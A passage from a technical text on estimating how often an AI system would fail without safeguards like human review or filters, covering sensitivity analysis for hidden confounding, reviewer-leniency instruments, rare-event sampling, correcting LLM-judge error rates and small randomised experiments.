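If the company can tolerate a 4% failure rate, it can drop review as long as the reviewed requests would have failed, without review, at most 1.7 times as often as similar unreviewed ones. This limit is the conclusion's *breakdown value*, the figure at which it stops holding. The conclusion that review helps is much more robust. Dropping review would increase the pilot's 1,480 failures unless the reviewed requests would have failed less than about a fifth as often as similar unreviewed ones. For that to be true, reviewers would have had to pick out the safest requests, so hidden confounding is a poor reason to doubt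 that review helps.

### Limiting the reviewers' choices or the outcomes

The *marginal sensitivity model* limits how strongly a hidden factor can affect who gets reviewed. Let $e_1(x)$ be the probability of review for requests with recorded features $x$, and $e_1(x,u)$ the probability when the hidden factor also has the value $u$. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e_1(x,u)\,/\,[1-e_1(x,u)]}{e_1(x)\,/\,[1-e_1(x)]} \;\le\; \Lambda,$$

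where the analyst chooses $\Lambda \ge 1$. Setting $\Lambda = 1$ means that the hidden factor makes no difference, which restores exchangeability. The hidden factor can be the potential outcome $Y(0)$ itself. In the pilot, the odds of review were 4 to 1 for risky requests overall and 8 to 1 for those that would fail unreviewed, so $\Lambda = 2$ is just large enough.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit the outcomes instead. Their *confounding function* is the difference in failure rates between two groups with the same recorded features. For the rate without review, it is

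$$\delta(x) = P(Y(0)=1 \mid A=1, X=x) - P(Y(0)=1 \mid A=0, X=x).$$

The failure rate for requests of kind $x$ is then the observed unreviewed rate plus $e_1(x)\,\delta(x)$. For risky requests in the pilot, this is $10\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 18\%$. Exchangeability means $\delta(x)=0$, and allowing every possible value of $\delta(x)$ gives the range with no assumption. The analyst can choose limits between these two cases, for example by assuming the reviewed rate is at most twice the unreviewed rate. The exponential tilt handles differences in traffic in a similar way.

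Bayes' rule connects the two models. The ratio of the reviewed to the unreviewed failure rate equals the odds of review among requests that would fail, divided by the odds among all similar requests. Limiting the reviewers' choices to $\Lambda=2$ therefore implies that the two failure rates differ by at most a factor of two, and in the pilot this limit gives the same range, 1.96% to 4.48%. The models can give different ranges when failures are common. If unreviewed requests of some kind fail 60% of the time, a factor of two allows the reviewed rate to reach 100%, but the marginal sensitivity model allows at most 80%, because it also prevents the success rate from falling by more than half, from 40% to 20%.

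Rambachan and colleagues prefer to assume limits on outcomes rather than on choices, because it is hard to reason about what influenced past judges, doctors or managers, especially when several people contributed to one decision. For an AI company, the better assumption depends on what it can find out. It may be able to justify a limit on its reviewers' choices if it can interview them or test what they notice, but grading a sample of stored answers would give it more direct evidence about outcomes.

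### Loans the bank didn't make

Rambachan and colleagues developed their method for *selective labels*, where people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant skips trial only if a judge releases them. Similarly, when a reviewer blocks an answer, no one sees what would have happened if it had gone through.

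The researchers used 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Applicants could turn down an offer for reasons the data don't show, such as a better offer from another bank. Those who accepted might therefore have differed in risk from otherwise similar applicants who declined.

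They trained a credit score on funded applications and asked how well it would predict defaults among all applicants. They assumed that unfunded applicants would have defaulted at least as often as similar funded ones, and varied the upper limit on how much more often.

| Most that unfunded applicants' default rate could exceed the funded rate | Squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.143 | 0.637 |
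| 1.5 times | not given | 0.575 to 0.705 |
| 2 times | 0.138 to 0.182 | not given |

The error figures look too high for a 2% default rate, since predicting that nobody defaults would give an error of only 0.02. The test data may have contained a larger share of defaults, so how much the range widens is more informative than its level. At a factor of two, the score could be slightly better than it looks or about a quarter worse.

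The score was less accurate for applicants with below-median incomes, with an error of 0.169 against 0.136 for the others. The two groups' error ranges start to overlap at a factor of 1.69. Beyond that, the data no longer prove that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants, though it still might be. The AUC ranges already overlap at a factor of 1.25, so any claim about a gap in ranking ability would be much weaker.

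Accounting for hidden confounding can also change individual decisions. Rambachan and colleagues built a cautious score that predicts the highest possible default risk if unfunded applicants default up to twice as often as funded ones. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching to this score would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

Another way to narrow the range is to use a *proxy outcome*, which is known for every case and related to the missing outcome. A lender might know whether a rejected applicant defaulted on a credit card. An AI company could use an automated grader's verdict on each stored answer as a proxy for later harm. Suppose the grader marks 20% of the reviewed risky answers as harmful, and its verdicts match the real outcome in 98% of unreviewed risky cases. If it is equally reliable on the reviewed answers, between 18% and 22% of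 them would have caused harm without review. With the other figures unchanged, the overall rate is between about 4.1% and 4.7%, a much narrower range than the factor of two gave. But the grader may be less reliable on the requests that reviewers chose, particularly if they noticed something it can't detect.

### Comparing two policies

A company often needs to know only which of two policies is better, and some of the uncertainty cancels out when it compares them. Suppose the company is considering reviewing all 20,000 risky requests and no routine ones, and wants to know whether reviewers would then see more of the requests that would otherwise fail.

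Under the assumption of half to twice as many failures, the current policy catches between 840 and 3,360 of these requests and the new one between 1,200 and 3,600. Both policies review the same 16,000 risky requests and catch every failure among them, so those failures don't affect the difference. The new policy gains the 400 known failures among unreviewed risky requests and loses the 40 to 160 among reviewed routine ones, so it catches between 240 and 360 more, with 4,000 fewer reviews. Subtracting the ranges ignores this overlap and gives anything from 2,160 fewer to 2,760 more, which is too wide for the company to tell which policy is better.

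Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a general method in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. They study cases where the outcome is visible only when the existing policy acts, for example by testing a patient. When that policy is compared with another on measures such as accuracy, the unknown outcomes of patients whom neither would test cancel. They prove that the gain from this cancellation grows with the uncertainty about those patients. There is no gain for positive predictive value, the share of tested patients who have the disease, because untested patients are not part of that calculation.

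Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to about 48,000 synthetic records of patients considered for a care programme for people at high risk. The records had the same averages and correlations as real ones. The existing policy combined doctors' judgement with an algorithm's risk score, and the proposed one used the algorithm alone. They used the marginal sensitivity model to compare how often each policy was right about the patients it turned away.

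With cancellation, the researchers found that the algorithm alone would do worse in every group except White patients under 65. When they calculated a separate range for each policy, they could draw a conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. If turning away a sick patient counts as ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one, the algorithm alone also had a higher expected loss. Guerdan and colleagues caution that these results do not conclusively assess the real policies.

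The narrower ranges still depend on the assumed limit on hidden confounding. When the researchers set $\Lambda = 1.4$ in simulations but made the confounding stronger than that, the ranges stopped covering the true difference.

### How large should the limit be?

Nobody can estimate $\Lambda$ or $\delta(x)$ from the log alone. A common approach is *calibration*, also called benchmarking. The analyst removes a recorded feature, measures how much the result changes and uses that change as a guide to what a hidden feature might do. According to *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025), the analyst can then check whether a hidden feature as strong as the removed ones would overturn the conclusion.

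McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, put the comparison into the assumption itself. In their simplest version, $\psi$ is the estimate using all recorded features, $\psi_{-j}$ the estimate without feature $j$, and $\psi_*$ the truth. They assume that

$$|\psi_* - \psi| \le \Gamma \max_j |\psi - \psi_{-j}|.$$

A value of $\Gamma=1$ means that hidden confounding moves the result no more than the strongest recorded feature does. The same approach can be applied to the pilot's failure rate, where removing the request label lowers the estimate from 2.8% to 1.47%, a change of 1.33 points. Setting $\Gamma=1$ therefore allows for an error of 1.33 points either side of 2.8%, and the resulting range of 1.47% to 4.13% misses the true rate of 4.4%. By this measure, the hidden cue is about 1.2 times as strong as the label, but the company could not learn that from the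 log.

McClean and colleagues tried the method on 5,000 births in Pennsylvania and estimated that smoking during pregnancy lowered birth weight by 272 grams. Parents' education was the strongest recorded confounder, and leaving it out changed the estimate by 47 grams. The effect remained statistically significant until hidden confounding was about three times as strong as education. But the 47 grams is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 118, and most analysts ignore this uncertainty. Ignoring it here made the result look too robust when $\Gamma$ was above two and, in one respect, not robust enough when $\Gamma$ was below two.

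Calibrating a sensitivity parameter against a measured factor can make a narrow margin easier to see. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) studied whether US patients who would die without treatment were equally likely to get the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid whatever their race. Their parameter $\gamma$ limits how much the probability of treatment can differ between patients who would die untreated and otherwise similar patients who would not. They found that Black patients were treated at a lower rate than White patients for $\gamma$ up to 1.11, and at a lower rate than Asian patients for $\gamma$ up to 1.21. Having diabetes, an important risk factor, corresponded to a $\gamma$ of 1.09. The finding for Black and White patients therefore holds with a hidden factor as strong as diabetes, but not with one much stronger.

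A figure like 1.11 isn't comparable with a $\Lambda$ of 2. The pilot's reviewers checked 89% of the risky requests that would fail and 78% of those that wouldn't. That is a ratio of 1.14 on the scale that Byun and colleagues use, but the same behaviour has $\Lambda=2$ and doubles the failure rate of the requests the reviewers chose. An analyst who treats 1.14 as negligible would miss more than a third of the failures.

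Critics of calibration accept that it helps with interpretation but doubt how much it can prove. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) cautions that calibration is not evidence that hidden confounding is absent, because it only expresses one strength of confounding relative to another. For the marginal sensitivity model, it also requires assuming that leaving out the hidden factor causes the same worst-case error for an individual as leaving out the recorded factor it is compared with. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) recommends calibration mainly to researchers who already know a lot about how people were assigned to treatment.

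Informal calibration may misjudge the sensitivity parameters even when what we know about the hidden factor is correct. In a simulation in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024), the recorded and hidden features were identical in every way, yet informal calibration badly underestimated one of the parameters. A more formal procedure recovered the correct values.

The result also depends on which features the analyst chooses. If a log contains two similar risk scores, removing either one changes little because the other carries nearly the same information, so each looks unimportant. McClean and colleagues suggest removing related features together. They also acknowledge that an analyst could pick weak features to make a result look robust. A company can guard against this by naming the comparison features before it sees the results. It should also justify its choice based on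 what its reviewers could see, since a reviewer who reads the whole conversation may have much better information than any field in the log.

### Lenient and strict reviewers

Differences between reviewers can provide information that calibration can't, because they can serve as an *instrument*, which is something that affects which cases get a safeguard but is otherwise unrelated to failure. The usual example is random assignment of cases to decision makers who differ in strictness.

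Suppose the company randomly sends 1,000 of its 20,000 risky requests to a lenient reviewer who checks only 100 of them. Of the 900 unchecked requests, 140 fail. Without review, those 140 would still have failed, and anywhere from none to all of the 100 checked requests would have failed too, so the failure rate for this reviewer's requests would be between 14% and 24%. The requests were a random sample, so the same range applies to all risky requests. If routine requests fail 1% of the time, the overall failure rate without review is between 3.6% and 5.6%.

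This range includes the true 4.4% and excludes the 2.8% that adjustment gave, even after allowing for chance in a sample of 1,000. The company has therefore found the hidden confounding without knowing which cue the reviewers used. In symbols, for a reviewer $z$ and requests of kind $x$,

$$P(Y=1, A=0 \mid x,z) \;\le\; r_0(x) \;\le\; P(Y=1, A=0 \mid x,z) + P(A=1 \mid x,z).$$

Each reviewer's decisions give a range as wide as the share of requests that reviewer checks. If a reviewer checked 80% of risky requests, the range would be 80 percentage points wide. With several reviewers, the analyst keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, but the method still needs at least one reviewer who checks few requests.

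Three assumptions replace exchangeability. *Relevance* means that reviewers differ in how often they check similar requests, which can be checked in the log. *Independence* means that requests are assigned to reviewers in a way unrelated to hidden causes of failure. This would be false if the lenient reviewer worked nights, when attackers were more active. The *exclusion restriction* means that the reviewer affects failure only through the decision to check. This would be false if the lenient reviewer also added warnings to unchecked answers.

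The last assumption can fail even when assignment seems fair. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (Kiani, Barton and colleagues, 2023) studied decisions to remove children from their homes and rejected leniency as a dependable instrument, because places that leave more children at home may also offer programmes that make those homes safer. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a weakly relevant instrument only widened the ranges, but violations of the exclusion restriction made them miss the true value.

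Some methods get a narrower range by assuming monotonicity, which means that a strict reviewer would check every request a lenient one would check. Rambachan and colleagues consider this particularly unlikely for randomly assigned decision makers. Two reviewers may notice different things, so the one who checks fewer requests may still check some that the other would not. The range above doesn't need this assumption.

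### Reversed decisions and earlier records

Quickly reversed decisions provide another source of information. Kiani and colleagues used data on children who returned home within 30 days of their removal, assuming that the removal had been a mistake and little else had changed. Similarly, an AI company could learn the effects of releasing some blocked answers by tracking what happens when a second reviewer releases an answer that the first one blocked. But the second reviewer releases the answers that look safe, so applying their failure rate to all blocked answers would understate the need for the safeguard.

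Records from before a safeguard existed avoid that problem because nobody had yet chosen which requests to protect. Byun and colleagues estimated the risk of death without Paxlovid from deaths among COVID-19 patients before the drug became available. Their estimate relies on the transport assumption, which here means that similar patients faced the same untreated risk in both periods.

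## What if failures are rare, or some requests were always safeguarded?

The pilot's 4,000 unreviewed risky requests have to stand for all 20,000 risky ones, so the log contains less information than its size suggests. Analysts measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

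To estimate the failure rate without review, the analyst gives each unreviewed routine request a weight of 1.11 and each unreviewed risky one a weight of 5. The 76,000 unreviewed requests then give about as precise an estimate as 52,900 equally weighted requests would. If the analyst also adjusts the weights for a launch where 40% of requests are risky, they become 0.83 and 10, and the effective sample size falls to about 22,200.

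The formula uses only the weights, so its result can still be too optimistic. A sample of 52,900 ordinary requests would give a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points around 2.8%. The real margin is wider, about 0.20 points, because the requests with large weights also have the least predictable outcomes. A sample of 27,000 ordinary requests would give the same margin.

### No failures in the log

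Suppose a company sees no failures in $n$ independent requests. If the failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$, a result known as the *rule of three*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

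With weighted data, the rule is only a guide and can give too low a limit. If none of the pilot's unreviewed requests had failed, applying the rule to the effective sample size of 22,200 would give a limit of 0.014% for the launch. But all the failures might come from risky requests. Seeing no failures among 4,000 of those only shows that they fail less than 0.075% of the time, and because they make up 40% of launch traffic, they could add 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. A safer limit is three times the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights, which also gives 0.03%.

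The requests must also be independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tests models by repeating the same safety prompts many times and treating each answer as a separate trial. Models with similar scores on a conventional test had quite different failure rates. But Broadwater warns that answers from one deployed system may be correlated, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. Similarly, 3,000 requests from 30 accounts are weaker evidence than the same number from 3,000 accounts.

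### Capping the weights

Analysts often cap large weights so that a few records can't dominate the estimate. Capping, also called truncation or clipping, reduces random error but adds bias. If an analyst caps the launch weights at 5 and divides by the new sum of the weights, risky requests make up 25% of the weighted traffic instead of 40%, and the estimated failure rate without review falls from 4.6% to 3.25%. The effective sample size rises from 22,200 to 42,700, so an analyst who looked only at that number would think the estimate had improved.

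With safeguards, capping the weights usually makes the system look too safe, because the cap tends to reduce the weight on dangerous requests. Reviewers tend to check most dangerous requests, so the few they leave unchecked get large weights. A doubly robust estimator is less biased, because the cap affects only its correction to the outcome model.

An analyst can try several caps on how much each record counts and see whether the estimate changes. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond IPS*, using a simulation of ad ranking at Meta. Caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave nearly the same error. A cap of 1, which stops any record from counting as more than one, did best only when the old and new policies mostly chose similar ads.

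### Looking where the failures are

If the company can choose which answers to grade, it can estimate the failure rate more precisely by grading a larger share of the suspicious ones. In an earlier example, a classifier flags 5% of requests, and the model fails on 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest, or about 1.1% overall. Grading 2,000 random answers gives a margin of error of 0.46 percentage points, while grading 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged answers gives 0.22. The raw failure rate in the second sample would be about 10%, so the analyst has to weight the two groups' failure rates by 5% and 95%.

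Only about one of the 1,000 unflagged answers would be a failure, but these answers can't be skipped because each additional failure among them raises the overall estimate by almost 0.1 percentage points.

Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describes a system of this kind that has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of content views that went to material breaking a platform's rules. A machine-learning model makes risky and widely seen content more likely to be sampled, and the weights keep the estimate unbiased. A language model labels the sample, so its mistakes can still affect the estimate.

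Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of ordinary replays. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times if a billion people run agents continuously. A developer can estimate the rate of such failures with *importance sampling*, which means replaying a prompt with a model altered to fail more often, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 answers sampled this way gave about the same estimate of harm as 10,000 ordinary ones for most prompts.

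The altered model must produce every important kind of failure. Suppose the original model fails once in a million answers, and half of those failures are of a kind that the altered model produces only once in a billion. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model would almost certainly miss that kind and give half the true rate. If one such failure did appear, its weight would be 500, and the estimated failure rate would jump to about 50%.

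In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the altered one. Their method regularly shifts effort towards partly written answers that the model's internal activity suggests will end in failure. It was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. All these methods apply only to failures that a grader can recognise in the answer.

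### Requests that a filter always stops

Weighting can't help if the log has no unprotected requests of some kind. For example, the earlier filter sent the 5,000 highest-scoring of 100,000 requests to a weaker model. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the filter's cutoff is 0.8, the log has no unprotected requests that scored above 0.8.

| Filter score | Requests | Failures by the main model | Failure rate |
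|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 89,000 | 35 | 0.04% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3,000 | unknown | unknown |
| 0.9 to 1 | 2,000 | unknown | unknown |

As before, the main model could fail on anywhere from 95 to 5,095 requests without the filter. In general, if a share $s$ of requests always got the safeguard and the rest failed at rate $r$ without it, then

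$$(1-s)\,r \;\le\; E[Y(0)] \;\le\; (1-s)\,r + s.$$

The range is as wide as the share of requests that always got the safeguard, which is five percentage points here. Susmann, McClean and Díaz prove a similar result for the effect of a treatment in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025). They also suggest using the worst-case range for cases that were almost certain to get one setting. If a kind of request escapes the filter once in a thousand times, each unfiltered record of it counts as 1,000 requests, so widening the range a little may be better than relying on so few records. In their simulations, this approach gave narrower and more reliable intervals than the usual estimators.

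When some requests were always safeguarded, another source of randomness can sometimes make up for the missing data. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness in users' clicks, and mentions earlier work that pools data from several countries or hospitals. By analogy, a company whose products have different cutoffs for applying safeguards could combine their logs, if similar requests fail equally often in each product.

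Without such data, the company has four options. The estimates below all use the log above. For the last estimate, suppose the main model would fail on 20% of the filtered requests.

| Response | Failure rate without the filter |
|---|---|
| Restrict the claim to scores below 0.8 | 0.10% of those requests, no estimate for the rest |
| Extrapolate, adding 1.5 points per band | 0.30% |
| Extrapolate, multiplying by four per band | 0.98% |
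| Assume changes of at most 10 points per band | 0.10% to 0.90% |
| Assume changes of at most 20 points per band | 0.10% to 1.60% |
| Replay 400 of the filtered requests | 0.9% to 1.3% |

Restricting the claim to cases whose treatment was uncertain is safe, but it answers a different question. Cui and Li (2025), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap*, prove that the data can determine a weighted average effect only if cases whose treatment was certain get no weight. An analyst can drop those cases or use *overlap weighting*, which weights each case by $e(x)(1-e(x))$, where $e(x)$ is its chance of treatment, so cases with a chance near one half count most. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) notes that both methods change the quantity being estimated if effects differ between cases. In the pilot, overlap weighting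 would raise risky requests from 20% to 31% of the total and give a failure rate without review of 3.8% instead of 2.8%. The 3.8% is a correct average for the reweighted requests, but their mix differs from the one users actually send.

The two extrapolations fit the last two observed bands equally well, but their answers differ by a factor of three. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, therefore replace the extrapolated line with a limit on how fast the failure rate can change:

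$$|r_0(x) - r_0(x')| \le L\, d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two cases and $L$ is the limit. The best bound for each unseen case comes directly from the observed cases, so it is easy to calculate. With a limit of 10 points per band, the failure rate is at most 12% in the first filtered band and 22% in the second.

The data can show that $L$ is too small but not that it is large enough. In the example, a limit of 10 points gives a range that misses the true rate of 1.1%. Khan and colleagues recommend trying several values and using knowledge of the subject to choose the distance. Choosing a distance is particularly hard for text, where a request about storing a chemical and one about weaponising it may differ by a single word.

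Replay is the best option for failures that are visible in the answer, because it replaces the assumption with observations. Grading 400 of the 5,000 filtered requests would narrow a five-point range to less than half a point.

Missing overlap can also be impossible to see in the log, for example if a reviewer always checks accounts that have warnings the log doesn't record. Cui and Li extend the marginal sensitivity model to this case. They require the limit on hidden confounding to hold for only a stated share of cases, and the others may have been certain to get one setting.

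### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

So far, the examples have assumed that the company knows which answers failed. At low failure rates, even a good automated grader can produce mostly false alarms. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers it passes. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.5%. The grader then reports

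$$0.1\% \times 0.9 + 99.9\% \times 0.005 = 0.59\%,$$

almost six times the true rate. Only about 15% of the answers it flags are real failures.

If the error rates are known, the analyst can solve this equation for the true rate $\theta$. With $p$ as the reported rate, the result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model graders:

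$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Here the correction gives $(0.0059 - 0.005)/0.895 = 0.1\%$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, Youden's $J$, is small. When failures are rare, it can also be unstable with a large $J$, such as the 0.895 here. If the analyst puts the specificity at 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.21%, and at 99.4% it is slightly below zero. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points requires about 19,000 acceptable answers with reliable labels.

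Having people check only the flagged answers is much cheaper. In 100,000 answers, the grader would flag about 590, and the checkers would find 90 real failures among them. Dividing 90 by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives 100, the correct number. False alarms no longer affect the estimate, but the company still needs to know what share of failures the grader misses.

That number can be large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, where an automated judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch, the judge reported no failures. Without human labels, nobody could have put an upper limit on the true failure rate, because a judge that detects nothing also reports zero. If the company knows the judge's sensitivity is 20%, the limit after $n$ clean reports is $15/n$ instead of $3/n$.

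Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable if the grader makes the same errors in both conditions, because the false alarms mostly cancel. They can be badly misleading if the grader's errors differ. Suppose a fallback model fails exactly as often as the main model but gives short, plain answers, on which the grader's specificity is 99.8%. The reported failure rate then falls from 0.59% to 0.29%, so the fallback appears to prevent half of all failures when it prevents none. Correcting the new rate with the old specificity would give a negative failure rate. The grader therefore needs a separate check under each safeguard setting. The checkers should not see which setting produced an answer, or their own errors may differ too.

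### Tests of corrected judges

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested how well a small set of better labels can correct a cheap judge's scores. Five language model configurations answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the scores treated as correct, so the study doesn't show whether the corrected scores agree with people's judgments. The method uses the answers scored by both models to fit a curve that estimates GPT-5's score from GPT-4.1 nano's, then applies that curve to the remaining answers.

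The method put 99% of pairs of configurations in the right order, at a fourteenth of the cost, with correct scores for 5% of the full set of answers. Across all sample sizes and label shares, it ordered an average of 94% of pairs correctly. Uncorrected 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value, but intervals that allowed for the uncertainty in the curve contained it about 95% of the time.

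Reusing old answers worked much worse. The researchers weighted each answer from one configuration by how much more likely another configuration was to write it. For the three configurations that really differed, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample size. Smoothing the weights raised it to at least 82%, but the smoothed estimates ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The effective sample size can be high even when the log lacks the kinds of answers a new model typically writes. The calculated probabilities were also unreliable, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two problems. A changed safeguard is easier to handle than a changed model, because a safeguard may have only two settings, while a model can write endless different answers.

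The correction can also fail for a particular system. One configuration gave deliberately unhelpful answers, and the judge's corrected scores for them were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan detected this by comparing corrected and true scores on a sample of the answers, and they recommend using 50 to 200 labels. That is enough to check average quality but not to detect rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 200 answers would contain a failure only about one time in five.

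They also compared their curve with the Rogan–Gladen correction on pairs of answers where the judge picked the better one. The curve's typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen. But when the share of wins differed between the labelled sample and the test data, the curve was off by up to 0.14, while Rogan–Gladen stayed within 0.007 on average. This matters for rare failures because a company will usually add extra failures to its labelled sample to have enough of them. It must then reweight the sample to match the real mix before fitting a curve.

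The labelled answers may also come from the wrong people or traffic. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) covers the case where human raters differ from the target population and skip some items. Its estimator has the same form as the earlier one for changed traffic, but it also uses an AI judge's rating to help predict the human ratings. The judge's instructions include a *persona*, which is a description of the kind of rater it should imitate.

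They tested it on invented data and on two sets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES. For PRISM, they used an AI model's ratings in place of human ones. DICES had 300 conversations with 25 human ratings each. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true average.

| Method | Invented data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of available ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
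| AI personas alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correction that assumes no sampling bias (RePPI) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated in one step | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows differ only in how they estimate the weights. Dividing one estimated probability by another gives erratic results for text, so the better version estimates the ratio directly. Even that version fell short of 95% on DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings. This version also relies on the transport assumption, that the same kind of rater would judge the same content the same way in both populations.

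### Logs that don't record the propensities

Most of these corrections need the probability of each logged decision, which many systems never store. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) evaluates a new model without these probabilities, using human labels on an old model's answers. It represents the meaning of each prompt and answer as a list of numbers, then weights the old answers to resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It then uses an AI judge's weighted errors on the old answers to correct the judge's ratings of the new ones.

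This method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on answers with similar meanings. On Chatbot Arena data, its estimates of how often people preferred a model's answers were off by an average of 1 to 5 percentage points, while a doubly robust estimator with estimated propensities was off by 6.5 to 13 points. On another benchmark, the method's average errors were 7 to 10 points and varied widely between repeats. An estimate that is off by even one point would be useless for a failure rate of 0.1%.

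Malmir and colleagues faced the same problem at Meta, where several systems together decide which ad a user sees and nobody records the probability of that choice. Their weights, which resemble the inverse-odds weights for changed traffic, come from a classifier that predicts which policy chose an ad. They use these weights both to train a model that predicts clicks and to correct its predictions.

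In simulations where the policies differed most, the combined method's estimate of a policy's value was off by 1.7% on average, compared with 7.6% for weighting alone and 7.2% for an ordinary prediction model. The simulated logs had no hidden confounding, but a company can't assume the same of its reviewers' decisions.

Malmir and colleagues also estimate what share of a new policy's choices have little or no support in the log. More data of the same kind can't remove the error from those choices, so they recommend a live test when the share is too large. They also recommended a live test after comparing five policies on real traffic, because the two that looked best were so close that their order reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples of the log.

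## How much does a small randomised experiment add?

A company can remove hidden confounding, instead of assuming limits on it, by randomly choosing which requests go without a safeguard. In the pilot with the hidden cue, adjusting for the recorded label gave an estimated failure rate without review of 2.8%, but the true rate was 4.4%. Suppose reviewers choose requests as before, but the company cancels the review of a random 5% of the 16,000 risky requests they pick. The answers to those 800 requests then go out unchecked.

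If 160 of the 800 fail, the estimated failure rate for all 16,000 is 20%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/800}$, or 1.4 percentage points. Each cancelled review represents 20 requests, so the company can expect 3,200 failures among the 16,000 without review. Adding 400 failures for the risky requests that reviewers left alone and 800 for routine requests gives 4,400, or 4.4%.

The experiment satisfies exchangeability because a random number can't depend on anything about a request, including anything a reviewer noticed but nobody wrote down. It satisfies positivity because every request the reviewers picked had a 5% chance of going unchecked. But the log must record which reviews the random number cancelled. If it marks those 800 requests only as "not reviewed", an analyst will mix them with the 4,000 that reviewers didn't pick, and will estimate a failure rate of 11.7% for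 risky requests and 3.1% overall.

Reviewers must also have no way to override the random number. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, describe an experiment in Lanarkshire that gave milk to schoolchildren. Some schools gave the milk to the children they thought needed it most, which badly damaged the comparison.

With review, about 16 of the 800 requests would have failed, so the experiment causes about 144 extra failures. A smaller experiment causes fewer but leaves a wider margin of error.

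| Risky reviews cancelled | Requests | Extra failures | 95% interval for the overall rate without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 29 | 3.4% to 5.4% |
| 5% | 800 | 144 | 4.0% to 4.8% |
| 20% | 3,200 | 576 | 4.2% to 4.6% |

Even the smallest version of the experiment would usually be enough to show that 2.8% is too low. However, the company can't know in advance how many extra failures the experiment would cause. If it trusted the log, it would expect only 64 from the 5% version, but the actual number would be higher the more the log understates the failure rate.

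These intervals still assume that reviewed routine requests would have failed as rarely as unreviewed ones. Also cancelling 5% of the routine reviews would test that assumption but cause about two extra failures.

Randomising doesn't make the result apply to other traffic. In this pilot, risky requests as a whole fail 18% of the time without review. If they make up 40% of requests after launch, the overall rate would be 7.8%, but only if the hidden cue is as common among risky requests as it was in the pilot. The experiment also doesn't measure how attackers would adapt once they learn that nobody is checking.

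### Making the experiment cheaper

The company could cancel reviews only in a sandbox, where simulated users and fake tools replace the real ones. This avoids real harm, but the company has to assume that real users would do what the simulated ones did. Grading stored answers already covers the failures visible in them, so a live experiment is worth running mainly to measure harm that happens later, which a sandbox reproduces least reliably.

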